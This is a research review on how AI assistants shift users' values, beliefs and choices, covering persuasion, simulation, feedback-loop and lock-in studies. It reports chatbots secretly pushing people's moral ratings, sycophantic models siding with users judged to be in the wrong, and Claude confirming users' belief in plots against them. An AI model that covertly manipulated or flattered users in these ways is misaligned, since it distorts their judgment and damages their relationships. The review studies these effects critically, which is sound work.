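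The questionnaire uses Schwartz's theory, which divides most values into four groups. Openness to change and self-enhancement (which includes achievement and power) concern a person's own interests. Conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (such as care for others) concern relations with other people. Participants rated descriptions of people from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and the researchers calculated

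personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

A score of zero means equal weight on both sides. At the start, every group's average was between −0.29 and −0.47, so people leaned towards social concerns.

Personal focus rose more after the AI conversations than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of people's starting scores). If the scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. More than half of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and people did not report caring much less about others.

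By the end of the third dilemma, the difference from the control group was close to zero for all three models. Scores in the AI groups had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's score had risen by 0.11, which accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing. Groups of 50 are too small to rule out a lasting shift of, say, 0.2 points.

The control group also read AI-written text, so the study isolates the effect of conversation and would not show whether the text itself changed people's priorities. The conversations also made that part of the experiment about four minutes longer for the AI groups. The extra time spent thinking and typing could have caused some of the shift, and talking to a friend might have had the same effect.

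Rahman and colleagues suspect that the direction of the shift comes from the models, which tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich societies, including a strong emphasis on autonomy and achievement. Models from three companies all moved people the same way, which fits this explanation. But the experiment did not test the explanation, and the format could also be responsible, since asking what someone should do with their life may draw attention to what that person wants.

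If the conversations had helped people discover their real priorities, the change should have carried over to the next dilemma. It mostly did not, so the conversations more likely shifted what people emphasized for a short time. Alternatively, people may have exaggerated their concern for others at first because it sounds good, and talking may have made them more honest for a while. The study cannot rule this out, but this explanation leaves open why the honesty wore off within one task.

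Participants had little sign that their priorities had shifted. They rated the three models about equally well, and these ratings did not reliably predict whose priorities had shifted. The advice they wrote used more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But the advice did not become more alike across participants, so comparing what they wrote would not have revealed the common shift in their priorities.

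Rahman and colleagues warn that a record of someone's values made right after a conversation with an AI system may partly reflect that conversation. They suggest measuring values beforehand, independently or after a delay. The warning applies to the labels in Blair's study and even more to the values cards, which a chatbot drafts during the interview.

A shift that fades within minutes can still matter if the person makes a decision before it fades. If the woman replies to the employer at the end of a conversation, she may give her career more weight than she would have an hour later. As with the political attitudes that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, it is unclear whether repeated conversations would renew the effect.

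### Assistants built to persuade

Deliberately one-sided assistants have changed people's views on specific issues. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about a debated topic with help from a language model set up to favour one side. Both their texts and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned towards that side. In a 2026 follow-up, most participants did not notice the influence, and warning them about it did not help. Suggestions from an interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions presented as static text, which fits the finding that conversation with a thinking partner had an effect beyond reading.

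Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested persuasion about right and wrong. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and had neutral chats in connection with four others. Each chat took about five minutes, according to Rahman. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5, and for a stricter view if they had rated it below 5. Participants rated the acts again immediately afterwards and about two weeks later.

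| Type of chat | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the chats, so it is safer to conclude only that the shift lasted.

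Part of the shift is hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and ratings that are extreme by chance tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The neutral chats do not control for this on their own, because they covered both high and low ratings, and movements in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation.

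They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is only indirect evidence, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and like that person just as much. A more important limit is that the chats had weak and inconsistent effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the same acts. If their underlying values had changed, one might expect their views on punishment to change too. The study therefore gives better evidence of lasting changes in verdicts on particular acts than of changes in the "moral values" its title refers to.

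*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) provides some evidence of a broader effect. Participants in the study talked at length with a chatbot that followed either a utilitarian outlook, which judges acts by their overall consequences, or a deontological one, which treats some acts as wrong whatever their consequences. Participants' general moral leanings moved towards those of their chatbot. The shifts were still strong two weeks later, though slightly weaker, and they extended to opinions on social and political policies.

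The experiments differ in more than the chatbot's instructions, so they do not establish that the effects of persuasion last and those of neutral conversation do not. Teng and colleagues asked people about the same acts each time, so participants could have remembered their new verdicts and repeated them. The effect might have been smaller if the questions had been about unfamiliar acts. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new questions, and might have found that some of the effect remained if they had returned to the original dilemma two weeks later.

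## Do simulations help people find out what they want?

A simulation shows people a particular outcome of a decision and lets them react to it, whereas a thinking partner asks them to reason about the decision. This could help because people often find a concrete case easier to judge than an abstract rule. The developers, for example, had to grade outputs before they knew their own criteria. Similarly, the woman with the job offer may not know how much she would mind weekends apart until she pictures one Sunday evening at the station. A simulation could help her find out before she accepts the job.

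Researchers have tried to help people find out what they want by rehearsing what an assistant will do, asking people to rate invented behaviour, and letting people talk to simulated versions of themselves or others.

### Rehearsing an assistant's conduct

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, describe a system that helps people organise university seminars by email. An organiser can't take back a message that offends a famous professor, so the system offers a rehearsal first. The paper follows an organiser called Lee, who has four speakers to invite and four dates to fill:

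1. Lee enters the dates and a short description of each speaker, such as a busy professor who often ignores emails. He also uploads some old emails, so that the system can copy his style, and reads through a set of ready-made rules on matters such as when to follow up.
2. An AI agent proposes a plan for the day and highlights the rule behind it. Lee approves or edits the plan and then the draft emails, and the agent applies his edits to later drafts.
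3. A language model plays the speakers and answers the emails. A simulated day takes a minute or two, and a dashboard shows who has replied and which dates are still open.
4. One speaker asks to appear by Zoom, which no rule covers, so the agent stops and asks Lee what to do. He allows it, and the system saves his answer as a new rule.
5. When Lee is satisfied, he uses the revised rules and email templates for the real invitations.

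Lee may learn something about his own wishes in step 4, because he had no rule about remote talks until someone asked for a remote talk. But the system turns his decision in one case into a general rule. He might have been making an exception for a professor he especially wanted, and under the new rule a student would get the same answer.

Ten people, all daily users of generative AI, tried the system on two consecutive days. On seven-point scales, their reliance on it rose from 4.9 to 5.75, and their sense that its rules and templates matched their values rose from 5.5 to 6.1. The effort they reported fell from 3.2 to 1.9, though this change was just short of statistical significance. They remained wary of letting it send clarification emails without checking them first, because these emails require someone to judge what is missing.

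The study had no control group, so practice with the software could explain much of the improvement. The ratings also concern comfort and effort, not self-knowledge. Better evidence of self-knowledge comes from a participant who said that simulated requests for funding had forced them to think about how to handle such requests and to write suitable rules. But the researchers had written the speakers' characters, and a request for extra funding was one of the problems they had prepared. Long and colleagues acknowledge that rules refined this way may partly reflect their own assumptions about how invited speakers behave.

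Two organisers then rehearsed with characters based on the people they planned to invite, before using the system for three real events. Their rules worked in predictable situations but needed further changes as real replies came in. One organiser went back to the simulation because "real life is super complex".

### Simulated people are too easy to deal with

GPT-4o, which plays the speakers in DoubleAgents, is fairly unrealistic as a customer in another setting. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers dealing with an AI service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of objecting. The agent succeeded more often with them than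 with people, which the paper calls an "easy mode".

On a realism index from 0 to 100, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, the best model scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 71.2. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Models also rated the agent too generously when they evaluated the conversations.

The human customers were acting too, and returning a purchase is not much like accepting an invitation. DoubleAgents also reduces the problem by instructing some speakers to be slow or awkward, but this covers only the difficulties someone thought to write down. Lee could finish his rehearsal confident in rules he has never tested on an annoyed professor. The problem can also affect training, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's ability to work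 with real people.

### Inventing behaviour for people to rate

A learner can also construct the cases it most needs someone to judge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, gave an early method for this. The learner first builds a model of how its environment works. It then searches for an imagined course of events, τ, that maximises

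J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how likely the events are under the learner's model, and J(τ) is how useful a judgment of them would be. The method uses four versions of J, which pick out different cases:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree, because a person's answer is likely to change their predictions
- behaviour that the current reward model rates as unusually good, because a person may see that it is bad
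- behaviour that it rates as unusually bad, to check that it has understood what is dangerous
- behaviour unlike anything the person has rated before

Searching for unusually good cases can expose mistakes that a learner would miss by asking only about what it is unsure of. Suppose the woman's assistant is certain that she would love a huge salary and an empty flat. It has no reason to ask about this, but if it describes the life it thinks she would like best, she can correct it.

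The constant λ sets how realistic the cases must be. Realistic cases worked best in a car-racing game, but the learner did better with unrealistic ones in a navigation task, because the training area kept it away from a trap it would later have to avoid. It learned to avoid the trap without ever entering it, while methods that relied on real behaviour from training failed 75 per cent of the time.

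Programs with a fixed reward function supplied all the ratings in these tests, so the tests could not show whether rating helps people discover what they want. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a virtual world to provide data for the learner's simulator. Raters then spent 10 hours judging simulated clips of an agent collecting apples by drawing a curve to show how well it was doing at each moment. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average and committed 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training than an agent trained with a standard method.

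This shows that people can usefully judge simulated behaviour. But the researchers told the raters to score by distance to the nearest visible apple and to mark down danger, so the raters did not have to work out what they valued. The instructions were also incomplete. An agent that maximised the scores would have stood beside an apple without eating it, so the researchers had to add a separate bonus for eating.

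### Conversations with an older self

In *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), people aged 18 to 30 described their lives and their hopes for the age of 60. A language model used these descriptions to play each person at 60, with an artificially aged photograph and invented memories. Of the 344 participants, 73 talked to their simulated older self for at least ten minutes. The others used an ordinary chatbot, filled in the questionnaire about their lives, or did neither.

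Anxiety fell by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among people who talked with a simulation of their older self. It fell by 0.12 with the ordinary chatbot, a difference that narrowly missed significance, and rose by 0.21 among people who did neither activity. People also felt more connected to their future selves, by 0.42 points compared with 0.06 for the chatbot. Scores for self-reflection and insight, the measures closest to knowing one's own values, hardly changed in any group. Some of the reported statistics imply about 380 participants instead of 344, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

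The comfort may come partly from the instructions, which describe the older self as successful in the chosen career and call for the happiest family stories of the past 30 years. Participants noticed that their older selves seemed to share their values, but the system had built those selves from the participants' own answers. If the woman described her ambitions, she would meet someone who had achieved them, which would not help her decide whether they were worth moving for.

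Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, applied the idea to real decisions. They asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name two options they were weighing, such as taking a job in New York or staying put. Most participants then spoke with one or more simulated older selves, each of whom had taken a different path and spoke in a copy of the participant's voice. The comparison group thought about the decision in their usual way.

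| Older selves people met | What the study counted | With older selves | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who took option A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| One who took option B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One for each option | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| One for each, plus one for a new option | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

With a single older self, the differences were seven people against three for option A and six against two for option B, which could be chance. The other two differences are statistically significant. But nobody suggested a new option to the comparison group, so the last row may show only that people sometimes accept a suggestion, and the same suggestion in a sentence on a screen might have worked as well.

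People can also change their minds without understanding themselves better. The simulation did not reduce people's inner conflict about the decision, or increase their sense of control, significantly more than ordinary thought did. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a randomised trial of career reflection in which a chatbot guided some people through exercises that included imagining a future self, while others wrote in a journal. The chatbot group ended up less committed to their career plans than the journal group, which could reflect either healthy or needless doubt.

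### Simulating the other people involved

The woman could also rehearse the decision with a simulated version of her partner. Some researchers have tried something similar for public decisions. In the system described in *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025), users play roles with competing goals, then answer questions about the trade-offs they made and what they would do differently. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation that informed real emergency preparations. The paper mainly offers lessons on designing such tools with the people who will use them, and does not test whether planners came to understand their priorities better.

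Simulated people can misrepresent the people they stand for. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites evidence that language models understate differences between people and exaggerate majority views, and reports that the models' answers differ systematically from human responses on consequential decisions. Models can also overstate differences. In *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), versions of GPT-3.5 produced differences between men and women on a topic where the researchers had expected none. GPT-4, however, showed no significant difference on abortion, where they had expected one.

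A simulated partner would therefore combine the woman's description of her partner with the model's idea of a typical one. She might trust the simulation more if it stayed in character for weeks, but *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with ADHD, warns that a consistent character can still be a stereotype. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defends the approach, but it also says that only rigorous testing against evidence can validate it. The woman could check the simulation more easily by asking her partner.

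### How a simulation could tilt the job decision

Suppose the assistant presents life in the new city as five scenes. The woman scores each one against her present life, which counts as zero. She gives 3 to a scene of rewarding work and −4 to a Sunday evening when her partner catches the train home. These invented scores show how the design could decide the result:

| Simulation | Average score |
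|---|---|
| Three work scenes and two Sundays | 0.2 |
| Four work scenes and one Sunday | 1.6 |
| Three work scenes and two Sundays, with the Sundays so vivid that they count double | −1.0 |
| Three work scenes and two Sundays, with a partner who never minds, so each Sunday scores −2 | 1.0 |

In the first three versions, she reacts to each kind of scene in the same way, but the choice and vividness of the scenes alone change the answer. In the last version, the simulator's assumption about her partner changes how she reacts. No mix of scenes is obviously neutral. Matching the scenes to how she spends the hours in her week would give work the most space, but a few hours on Sunday may matter more to her than a whole day at the office.

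A simulation could also reinforce errors that people already make when they predict their feelings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe how people concentrate on a few features of the future, assume that their present mood will last, and underestimate how well they will cope. A vivid scene of the first Sunday apart could encourage all three errors, especially if she watches it on a lonely evening. She could ask for the same futures with different scenes and a less agreeable partner. If her preference stayed the same, it would depend less on how the assistant had told the story.

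### Comparing the simulation with the real event

The studies with participants mostly measured comfort, effort, mood and changes of mind. All of these could improve or shift even if a simulation gave someone a false idea of what they wanted. A stronger test would compare what people say about a simulated event with what they say after the real one.

Researchers could run a simple test with DoubleAgents. Some organisers would decide how to answer a simulated speaker who asks to give a talk over Zoom, and the system would save their decision as a rule. When a real speaker later made the same request, the system would hide the rule and ask them to decide again. Other organisers would write their rules without a rehearsal, and the researchers would compare how often each group's rules matched its later decisions.

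For the job offer, researchers could recruit couples about to spend a trial month in different cities. Before leaving, some would go through a simulation and others would read a plain description with the same facts. Everyone would then predict, from 0 to 10, how much particular things would bother them, including the Sunday evenings. During the month, an interviewer who did not know which group they were in would ask how much those things did bother them, on the same scale. Smaller gaps between the two ratings in the simulation group would be evidence that the simulation helped people anticipate their reactions.

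The researchers would also have to compare the two groups' later answers. If the simulation group minded the Sundays less, the simulation might have changed how they experienced the separation, which could make their predictions look accurate. A month leaves little time for people's values to change for other reasons, but it would reveal little about year five. A longer study would also be limited, because people who took the job could report only on the life they chose.

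## What repeated rounds of mutual learning do to people's views

If the woman with the job offer keeps using her assistant for two years, it will learn from hundreds of her judgments, many of them made after hearing its views. A small error on either side might fade as the two correct each other, or it might grow slightly each time it passes between them. Most of the experiments described so far lasted one session, so they can't show which happens.

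Repeated exchanges with an AI system could change a person's perception, beliefs or values. For example, a woman deciding whether to move to a new city with her partner might start to see sadness in her partner's face when there is none, come to believe that her partner would be miserable there, or care less about whether her partner is miserable. Discussions of AI influence often don't distinguish between these changes. Most of the evidence concerns perception and belief, and almost none of it follows the same people over more than one session.

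### How a small bias grew

The clearest experiment on a bias passing from people to an AI system and back concerns perception. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and say whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified new groups as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

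The bias grew because a network trained to match people's answers can match more of them by exploiting any lean, especially if the answers are otherwise hard to predict. Suppose people answered at random, except that they said "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A network that answered at random with the same lean would match them in about 50 per cent of cases, but one that always answered "more sad" would match them in 53 per cent. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random answers with this lean, it answered "more sad" every time. When they used accurate answers with the same lean, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. Judgments about values may be at least as noisy as judgments about faces, so a system trained only to predict them could enlarge a slight lean in the same way.

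A new group of 50 people judged 150 groups of faces on their own and then 300 more with the network. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time when working alone, and 56.3 per cent of the time in their first answers when working with the network. They gave those first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it.

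Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or believed that the answers came from a different source.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they saw | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI system's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The network's | Another person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI system's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
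| Other people's | Another person's | No significant rise | No significant rise |

Both the network's stronger lean and the AI label contributed to the effect. People changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when they disagreed with a system they knew was AI, compared with 11 per cent when they disagreed with a person.

An accurate AI system had the opposite effect in another experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with one algorithm that was always correct, one that guessed about 25 points too high, and one whose errors were random. Again, people had to answer before they saw the algorithm's estimate. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, while the biased one raised their estimates by about 2 points. In follow-up studies, people worked with either the accurate or the biased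 algorithm for five blocks, and both the improvement and the bias grew with time. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the effects were about equally large.

Repeated exchange with an AI system can make people's perception more or less accurate, depending on whether the system is right. On questions of value, such as how much a career should matter to a particular person, nobody could build an algorithm that is always right.

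Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced White men in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. Asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked a White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing these pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. The test measured a belief about who holds the job, which people can have without thinking that White men ought to hold it.

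The loop in the faces experiment also ran only once, from one group of people through a network to another group. Nobody trained another network on the second group's more biased answers, so the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is an extrapolation. They leave open how long the bias lasts. The first group's share of "more sad" answers fell with practice from 57 per cent in the first block to 52 per cent in the later ones, which suggests that people can partly correct their bias when they aren't learning from a biased system.

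### Believing that an AI system has predicted you

After two years, the woman may feel that her assistant knows what she will do before she does. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether this kind of belief affects people's choices. They used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A participant can take both Box A and Box B or only Box B, and an AI system has supposedly already predicted the choice. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and otherwise it is empty.

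Participants cannot change what is in the boxes, so taking both always pays a dollar more. But across the first two studies, about 43 per cent of people gave up the dollar when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with about 18 per cent when they thought a random device had filled the box. There was no working predictor, so the belief alone produced the difference.

Some philosophers defend leaving the dollar on the grounds that your choice is evidence of what a good predictor foresaw. By this reasoning, if the predictor is right with probability p, Box B alone is worth 3p dollars and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars, so Box B alone is worth more only if p is above two thirds. In the second study, participants put the AI system's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, which would make Box B alone worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14. Those who left the dollar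 were not significantly more confident in the system than those who took it.

Confidence in the system explains little of the difference between participants. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in whether they treat their final choice as independent of what they expected to choose. The researchers interpret the effect as a change in reasoning, and participants rarely explained their choice by saying they preferred one option. The study is evidence that an AI system can change what people do without changing their values.

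Another 201 people made the choice five times and saw the outcome after each round. They didn't know that the system always made the same prediction. Its accuracy rose from 51 to 59 per cent because people changed their behaviour, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that when the system always predicted that people would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, so more and more of them learned to take the dollar. More strikingly, 31 per cent of this group still left the dollar in the last round, twice the share who had done so with a random device in the second study.

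Predictions from human experts had a similar effect. In hypothetical scenarios, such as a job interview, participants made the choice equivalent to leaving the dollar 27 per cent of the time when an AI system had made a prediction, 37 per cent when a human expert had, and 11 per cent when nobody had. An assistant differs from a human expert mainly in being available every day. If it told the woman that it had known for months she would stay, she might feel less free to move. The experiments don't test this directly, because participants never saw a prediction before they chose.

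### When everyone consults the same system

A single AI system can also learn from many people and then advise them all. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant in a group and the alternatives fade, which is broader than an assistant holding one person to her past beliefs or values.

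In their formal model, one AI system and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports an estimate. The AI system combines these reports and gives everyone the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier reports. They therefore count the same measurements twice and report their next estimates with more confidence than they should, and the system learns from those. The group ends up certain of a wrong answer if

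(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each person's report and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the system. The product on the left is how much a piece of old evidence grows on one trip from people to the system and back. If it is 0.9, evidence that has made 20 trips counts for only 12 per cent of what it did at first. If it is 1.1, the evidence counts for 6.7 times as much, and early errors eventually swamp anything people measure later.

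With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough, and with a million, weights slightly above 0.001 are enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large population won't necessarily cross the threshold. They also mention that fact-checking could counteract the effect. People could avoid the problem if they knew how much of the system's answer came from them and discounted that part, but the way developers train these systems makes that hard to know.

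The model is about beliefs, because it assumes that everyone is trying to find a true quantity. It could explain how a population comes to agree about values with growing confidence, but not show that those values were wrong, since there is no true quantity to compare them with.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each with an opinion on a topic such as population decline. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, then revised their own. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the range. This shows that the process can work in ordinary language as well as with numbers. However, the copies were told how far to trust the authority, they received no new evidence, and the same model was used for the authority and every copy. People would differ more from one another and would have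 other sources of information.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a year of real conversations between about 167,000 people and two families of ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

They also expected the trend in variety to turn down whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three dates they could test. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures changed in the expected direction, but only two of the changes were statistically significant. The change in the main measure narrowly missed significance.

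Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. A new version may answer differently or attract different uses, so a downturn in variety does not necessarily mean that the system learned people's views and passed them back. Variety in messages is also a poor measure of values. If the woman spends a month asking only about her partner, her messages will be less varied, but she may care about as many things as before.

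### An assistant that holds people to their past

Lock-in can also occur when everyone has a separate assistant, even one that earns no reward for preserving a person's initial preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, models a process in which conversations with an assistant draw a person back towards its somewhat outdated picture of her. The model tracks three things:

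- The environment is the set of values that would serve the person best in current conditions. It drifts at speed v.
- The person's own values move towards the environment at rate w, as she learns from experience. The assistant pulls them towards its picture of her at rate a.
- The assistant's picture moves towards her current values at rate l.

The paper calls a "alignment strength", although it measures influence on the person. After a while, all three move at speed v, with the environment in front, the person behind it and the assistant's picture last. The picture moves at l times its distance from the person, so this distance must be v/l. The person moves forward at w times her lag behind the environment, while the assistant pulls her back at a times v/l. Her net speed has to be v, so

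w × lag − a × v/l = v

and therefore

lag = v(a + l) / (l × w)

The table uses the paper's default values of v = 0.002 for drift and w = 0.05 for personal learning. The last column applies the same equations to a different case, in which the environment changes suddenly and then stays constant.

| Assistant's pull (a) | Assistant's learning rate (l) | Person's lag behind the environment | Distance between person and assistant | Steps to get halfway after a sudden change |
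|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 27 |

The distance between the person and the assistant does not depend on the pull. In the third row, she is 12 times as far from the environment as from her assistant, but it seems to understand her as well as it did in the first row, so she has no warning that anything is wrong. In the model, she uses the assistant less as her distance from it grows, but at a distance of 0.02 she still uses it 99.8 per cent of the time. The paper calls this a trust trap.

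Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides a distance she would otherwise notice between her values and the assistant's picture of them. According to the paper's formula, if that distance were 0.8, she would use the assistant only 4 per cent of the time. If flattery hid 90 per cent of the distance's effect, she would use it 73 per cent of the time.

These results describe a delay, which is weaker than lock-in in the ordinary sense. If the environment stops changing, the person and her assistant both eventually catch up with it, even when the pull is strong. A delay can still do damage if conditions keep changing or someone has to decide before catching up. In one extension, the delay also spreads to institutions, because they follow people's values. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, the environment changes at half its outside speed when assistants have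 no pull, and at a seventh of its outside speed when the pull is 0.5 and l is 0.1.

Two of the model's assumptions largely determine its conclusions. One is that the assistant can only pull a person towards her past and never tells her anything new, so the best amount of influence is bound to be zero. In the dots experiment, the accurate algorithm brought people closer to the right answer, which cannot happen in this model.

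The other assumption is that fitting the environment is good. Suppose the woman takes the job and all her colleagues put their careers before their families. If those values get people ahead there, her loyalty to her partner counts as a lag in the model, and any weakening of it counts as progress. The paper acknowledges this limitation, noting that holding on to old values could protect people against a harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights. The formula therefore shows how an assistant might slow a change in values, but it can't be used to judge whether the change is worth making.

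The paper suggests that an assistant could weaken its pull and learn faster whenever the person's values fit the environment poorly. It would need a way to measure which values fit the environment. Faster learning alone doesn't require such a measure, and it cuts the lag in the table from 0.24 to 0.08. But a fast-learning assistant would also pick up passing moods, including the brief shifts that a reflective conversation can cause.

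Faster learning could make matters worse when everyone shares one system. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a system that gives more weight to what people report is more likely to lock a group into an error, because it feeds those reports back to people as if they were new evidence. In the DeepMind model, people don't mistake their own views for independent evidence, so giving the system a more up-to-date picture of them can only help. Designers would need to know which process is stronger in practice, but nobody has yet measured the pull, the learning rates or the degrees of trust in real use.

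### Why people return to flattering assistants

These loops continue only if people keep using the AI systems. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. When the Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

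Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of this flattery. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either flattered them or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a flattering or non-flattering model for eight rounds. The table gives the difference in effect between flattering and non-flattering replies.

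| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments and had the smallest effects, about one point for being right and half a point for repair on seven-point scales. Some of the differences may also come from the non-flattering replies, since being told you were wrong could lower your confidence. The experiments don't separate this from the effect of flattery.

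Changing the label made no significant difference to either judgment in the experiment that tested it, although the AI label had mattered with the faces. Perhaps people defer to an AI system about faces because they expect it to see better than they do, but welcome agreement about a quarrel from anyone. If so, reminding the woman that her assistant is only a machine would do little to protect her from its flattery.

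People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering models more and were more inclined to use them again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the work, also reports that flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. An assistant that keeps taking the woman's side might therefore leave her partner's point of view out of the conversation without arguing against it.

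The experiments measured changes in what people believe about their own conduct and what they intend to do about it. Someone can wrongly decide that she was in the right while valuing fairness as much as before. Each participant also had only one exchange, and someone who wants to use a model again may not keep using it for months. The experiments do support one step in the loop, in which people reward replies that make them less willing to reconsider. If developers train on that approval, the next model may flatter users more.

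### Displaced judgment in real conversations

Large records of real use can show how often people hand their judgment to an AI system. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They used language models to rate each relevant conversation for its potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

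In this study, "potential" for distorted value judgments means that users ask the assistant to decide what is right. A severe case would be a user who says she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. They checked for these signs in conversations with moderate or severe potential, so the last column of the table is not a share of the middle one.

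| What could be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Even at this low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varies by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, which would include the woman's, had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

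Flattering agreement was the most common way of distorting beliefs. In some conversations, Claude confirmed that users were the victims of elaborate plots. In others, it scripted romantic messages word for word, and users appeared to send them with little or no change. Some people later regretted sending messages they felt were not really their own.

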